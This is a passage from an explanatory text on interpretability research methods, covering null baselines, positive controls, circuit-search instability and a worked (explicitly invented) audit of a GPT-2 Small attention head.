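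Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what the model has gathered in others. Makelov and colleagues offer a more specific explanation. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention along one direction of the MLP layer's activations. When they removed the part of that direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the intervention almost completely stopped working. An edit can therefore activate a dormant route through a layer, whether or not the layer already stored the fact.

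Hase and colleagues don't conclude that tracing is useless. It measures where a model carries information about a fact while processing a prompt, not where changing the weights would best alter the answer. Tracing also identified the last token of the subject as important, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token than when it targets other tokens.

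## Which controls catch a misreading before it is reported?

Every tool for looking inside a transformer, including patching, produces a number or a picture even when there is nothing to find. Researchers can check a result in three general ways before they publish. They can set a null baseline by running the same method where there is nothing to find, such as on random directions, shuffled labels or an untrained model. They can run a positive control by checking that the method finds something they already know is there. They can also write down a rival explanation that predicts a different result, then run an experiment that can distinguish the two.

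### Results from a dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time picked out places in the brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from this experiment and reports similar results from neural networks.

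The same error is easy to make with GPT-2 Small. Suppose a beginner tests whether each of the model's 144 heads responds to some property, and accepts any result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. About seven heads will pass even if none of them responds to it. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so that a head passes only if chance would produce its result less than 0.035% of the time.

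That correction doesn't help when a result easily beats guessing but would not beat an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative far better than guessing. But probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer. Words like "awful" indicate a sentence's sentiment, and probes can still use them after they have passed through random layers. The gap between the trained and random models widened in the later layers, so a larger sample might have shown a statistically significant difference.

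To turn such a comparison into a p-value, one counts how many of the B random networks score at least as high as the trained one:

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random networks scores as high as the trained model, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. A newcomer can therefore run a usable test with this many networks, without retraining the model.

The right baseline depends on the claim. In another test, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's vectors for their names. Before the first layer, the probe already explained about 45% of the variance. When the researchers kept the trained token vectors but randomised all the later layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained layers ended clearly above that. The trained model's lead over guessing shows that the information is present, but the trained layers' contribution is measured by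 its much smaller lead over the random layers.

| Claim | Baseline | The claim fails if |
|---|---|---|
| This direction is special | Random directions in the same layer | They score as high |
| The probe detects this property | The same probe trained on shuffled labels | It does as well |
| The layers compute this property | Trained token vectors, then random layers | A probe does as well there |
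| Training produced this feature | The same network with random weights | Similar features appear there |
| The answer depends on this head | Other heads in nearby layers | Removing them does as much harm |

Heap and colleagues used the random-weights baseline on autoencoder features, and control tasks for probes are a stricter relative of shuffled labels.

Interventions also need baselines. In one experiment, pushing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations along a direction for harmfulness seemed to switch 23% of its replies between compliance and refusal. Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the test and added 20 random directions of the same length. This time the harmfulness direction switched none of 100 replies, while some random directions switched more than half of the replies on which the model was nearly undecided. Counting switched replies therefore gave no evidence that the harmfulness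 direction had a special role.

### Known answers as a test of the method

A positive control can reveal when a method reports nothing because it is unable to detect anything. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) wrote statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it has any unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had written into the model by hand, matched the ideal, while the circuits discovered in transformers met the criteria to varying degrees. The results on the synthetic circuits make it less likely that a discovered circuit falls short because of a flaw in the tests.

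In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson described six measurements that had produced believable numbers for the wrong reason. All six came from one research programme on what makes language models refuse requests.

In the first, a positive control scored below the random baseline. The measurement was a projection fraction, the share of a direction's length that lies within a chosen subspace. Reblitz-Richardson used it on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct to test whether directions such as the one for refusal lie within a three-dimensional subspace for moral content. Known moral directions, the positive control, should score high. At the last token before the model's answer, they scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.557 for random directions that varied in the same way as the model's activations. Because the known moral directions fail the test at that token, a low score for refusal there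 would not show that refusal has nothing to do with moral content, as a newcomer might report.

The cause was that activations at this token vary along few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

Here the λ_i are the variances along the activations' principal directions. The ratio is d if the variance is spread equally over d directions, and 1 if a single direction has all of it. At this token the ratio was 14.7. A random direction in a d-dimensional space typically has about √(3/d) of its length within a three-dimensional subspace. For d = 14.7 this fraction is 0.45, which is inside the range of the known moral directions. For d = 4,000 it would be 0.03, and a real moral direction would stand out easily.

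A low participation ratio doesn't always ruin the measurement. In GPT-OSS-20B, the moral directions still beat the baseline, 0.53 versus 0.48, at a position with a similarly low ratio. Running the positive control at the position under study is safer than judging by the ratio alone.

### Parts that add up to three times the whole

The second case split what a model writes along the refusal direction into contributions from each head and MLP layer. These contributions should add up to the actual total, so the ratio of their sum to that total should be 1. For OLMo-3-7B-Instruct it was 3.05. To catch missing contributions, Reblitz-Richardson had set a rule that rejected any ratio below 0.90, but the rule had no upper limit, so the result passed.

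OLMo-3 uses reordered normalisation, which means it normalises the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. The calculation had left out that step. For any one token, this normalisation multiplies each entry of the vector by a fixed number. Multiplying every head's contribution by the same numbers brought the ratio to 0.9999. The correction shrank the scores and also raised the MLP layers' share of the total from 0.23 to 0.384. The new rule accepts only ratios between 0.90 and 1.10.

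A few lines of code can check that direct logit attribution (DLA) scores add up correctly. Passing this check shows that the arithmetic is right, but the usual reading of the scores may still be wrong. In GELU-4L, for example, the scores add up correctly, but the head that favours "bottom" over "top" regardless of the text still looks important.

### An outcome with no room to move

The third problem arises when the outcome is already at its maximum. Reblitz-Richardson patched the content of harmful requests into a run on other requests, or the reverse, and measured how far an internal signal for refusal moved. In OLMo the signal moved consistently, by 0.083. In Llama-3.1-8B it rose on some prompts and fell on others (standard deviation 0.31), which looked like a faulty patch.

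Llama already refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful requests before any patch, so the refusal signal had almost no room to rise. To check whether the patch worked, Reblitz-Richardson measured a second outcome that it should also affect, the model's moral judgement of the request. That judgement shifted consistently, so the patch worked and the refusal signal was the wrong thing to measure on those prompts.

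In GPT-OSS-20B, the same problem produced a result that looked very clean. Reblitz-Richardson began the model's reasoning with a few words that either incriminated or exonerated the request. Incriminating words made the model refuse all seven harmless requests, while exonerating words didn't make it comply with any of seven harmful ones. Reasoning seemed able to push this model only towards refusal, and the confidence interval had a width of zero.

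The interval had no width because resampling seven failures always gives seven failures. Even if the true success rate were 35%, seven failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The comparison was also unfair because the model initially refused the harmful requests firmly but had no equally firm initial response to the harmless ones. With stronger exonerating words, it complied with six of ten harmful requests, and with five of ten in a repeat. Where possible, it is better to test on prompts whose outcome could easily go either way.

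In one of the other three cases, the random baseline was so close to its maximum (0.92 in Qwen2.5-7B) that no direction could beat it. In another, an extreme dimension affected different tokens from the ones under study. The third compared two models at a layer where one model's answer was already determined.

Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated each failure on only one or two of four models, and acknowledges that the list contains only failures that somebody caught. The list is useful as a set of warnings, but it doesn't show how common the failures are. An earlier paper from the programme also mistakenly reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. The ratio fell to about 2 after a correction for the size of the activations. Someone noticed the mistake on rereading the paper after publication, so there is no evidence that the programme's written checks would have caught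 it.

### An explanation as a statistical estimate

A circuit is usually found by searching with a sample of prompts, so it is an estimate, and another sample could give a different one. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this variation on three standard tasks, including the Mary-and-John task, and three models (GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). For each, they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and searched for the circuit again each time.

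The researchers compared circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Circuits were more stable when the researchers paraphrased the prompts (0.799) than when they resampled them. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if it reaches 0.8 under resampling.

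Much of the instability comes from the prompts. When the researchers measured each connection's effect in GPT-2 Small exactly, the effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average. With a fast approximation, which most automatic searches need, the variation often exceeded the average, though a better approximation would remove that extra noise. The study tested only one family of search methods, so its figures don't apply directly to circuits that people worked out by hand, such as the name-mover circuit.

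The circuit a search finds also depends on the search settings. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the task of predicting a later year than the one in the prompt, one combination of settings found a circuit of 10 connections and another found a circuit of 28. The two circuits shared only three connections, yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts. A newcomer who ran only one search would have no reason to suspect that the other circuit existed.

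### Several circuits that fit equally well

More prompts would reduce the noise, but several explanations may still fit perfectly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows this with a tiny network in which components A and B both copy the input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A, only B, or both reproduces the network's output. Preferring the smallest circuit still leaves a choice between A and B, which are interchangeable.

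A further intervention does settle the question. If X is 0 and the experimenter sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Without those experiments, the experimenter could report only that either route is enough and that the data don't distinguish between them. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

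In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in trained networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork separately and found 85 that computed XOR without error. Each of these had, on average, about 536 ways to label its neurons as logic gates that matched the neurons' activations, for a total of more than 45,000.

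That total probably exaggerates the disagreement, since a circuit with one harmless extra connection counts as a new circuit. The networks were also tiny and weren't transformers. It's unclear how many circuits to expect in larger models, because the count rose steeply with the size of the hidden layers but fell when a network had to learn several functions at once. Still, the result shows that a perfect score for one circuit isn't evidence that it is the only one.

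*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report all the explanations that fit, how much the result varies across datasets and settings, and which baselines it beat. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

### An invented audit: "The Eiffel Tower is in"

This example and its numbers are invented. A beginner gives GPT-2 Small the text "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the model continues with "Paris". Looking through the 144 attention patterns, the beginner finds a head that gives "Eiffel" a weight of 0.6 at the final "in". The head's direct logit attribution is +1.2 for "Paris" over "Chicago". The beginner claims that this head supplies the answer by reading "Eiffel".

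The audit needs a second prompt, "The Willis Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Chicago". The logit difference, Paris minus Chicago, is 4.0 on the first prompt and −3.0 on the second. We assume that both tower names have the same number of tokens. With a real tokeniser this needs checking, because a mismatch could make a patch copy values to the wrong positions.

The beginner starts with a positive control. Replacing the starting vectors of "Eiffel" with those of "Willis" amounts to changing the word, so the logit difference must change from 4.0 to −3.0. If it stays near 4.0, the code is faulty and none of the later results can be trusted. The same code should also identify the known name movers on the Mary-and-John sentence.

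The next control is a null baseline for the DLA score. If the head scores +1.2 for "Paris" on unrelated text as well as on the Willis prompt, it favours "Paris" whatever the prompt, and the claim fails. An attention weight of 0.6 on the second word of every prompt would weaken the claim less, since a head can always attend to the same position and still read whichever name is there.

The strongest rival explanation is that earlier layers collect what the model knows about the Eiffel Tower at the position of "Tower", and that the head reads it from there. To weigh two explanations, *My research process key mindsets truth seeking*, a post in which Nanda gives advice to researchers, recommends asking under which of them an observation was more likely. In odds form,

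odds after = odds before × P(observation | claim) / P(observation | rival)

If an attention weight of 0.6 on "Eiffel" has a probability of 80% under the beginner's claim and 60% under the rival, observing it raises the odds of the beginner's claim by a factor of only 1.33. The attention map is therefore weak evidence for the claim, even though we would expect that weight if the claim were true.

A better experiment changes what the head reads at one position at a time. The beginner replaces the value vector there with the one from the Willis run and leaves the attention weights alone. The explanations now predict different DLA scores:

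| Explanation | Score after the swap at "Eiffel" | Score after the swap at "Tower" | Score on the Willis prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head reads "Eiffel" | Much lower | About the same | Much lower |
| The head reads "Tower" | About the same | Much lower | Much lower |
| The head always favours "Paris" | About the same | About the same | About the same |

If the scores are 1.1, −0.7 and −0.8, the head is reading almost everything from "Tower", and the claim about "Eiffel" is wrong.

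The beginner also claimed that this head answers the question. To test this, they replace the head's whole output with its output from the Willis run, recompute the later layers, and do the same for every other head. The logit difference falls from 4.0 to 3.8 for this head, and at least as far for 30 of the other 143 heads. By the formula above, p is 31/144, or about 0.22, so the head doesn't stand out. Self-repair may be hiding part of its effect, but the beginner can't assume that without testing it.

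The beginner is left with a much smaller claim, that on this prompt the head reads a signal at "Tower" that favours "Paris". Even this claim needs testing on other landmarks, because the beginner picked the most striking of 144 heads on a single prompt.

### Common mistakes, and how common they are

Nanda estimates in *My research process key mindsets truth seeking* that at least half of papers are basically useless because the researchers weren't sceptical enough. He often dismisses a paper because nobody tested a simple, boring explanation that would account for the results. He warns that, to the researcher, a lack of scepticism just feels like doing research.

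Nanda says the main danger early in a project is getting attached to one or two ideas. Researchers should usually put most of their probability on an explanation they haven't thought of yet. He also warns against too much doubt at this stage, since following up an unproven idea often leads to a good test for it. Later, the standard should be higher. Researchers who present individual cases should choose them at random, because it is very easy to pick flattering ones without noticing. An exception is when they claim only that at least one example of something exists, since one good example is then enough. When writing up, researchers are tempted to exaggerate and leave out limitations, and he thinks less of papers that do.

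Other mistakes are purely technical. The first token is usually an attention sink, so including it in an average can distort the result. Chat models are built for a particular format for each turn, and the wrong format may make the model only slightly worse, which is hard to notice. A steering vector can have very different effects at different strengths, so testing it at only one strength is unreliable.

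Nobody seems to have measured how often beginners make any of these mistakes. Nanda's figure is a personal impression about papers, many of them by experienced researchers. The closest measurement is from Bolukbasi and colleagues' BERT study, where annotators sometimes saw patterns in random sentences, but it doesn't show what people would then conclude about a model. One could measure the error rates by giving newcomers models with hand-written circuits, asking them to explain the models' behaviour, and counting the wrong answers.
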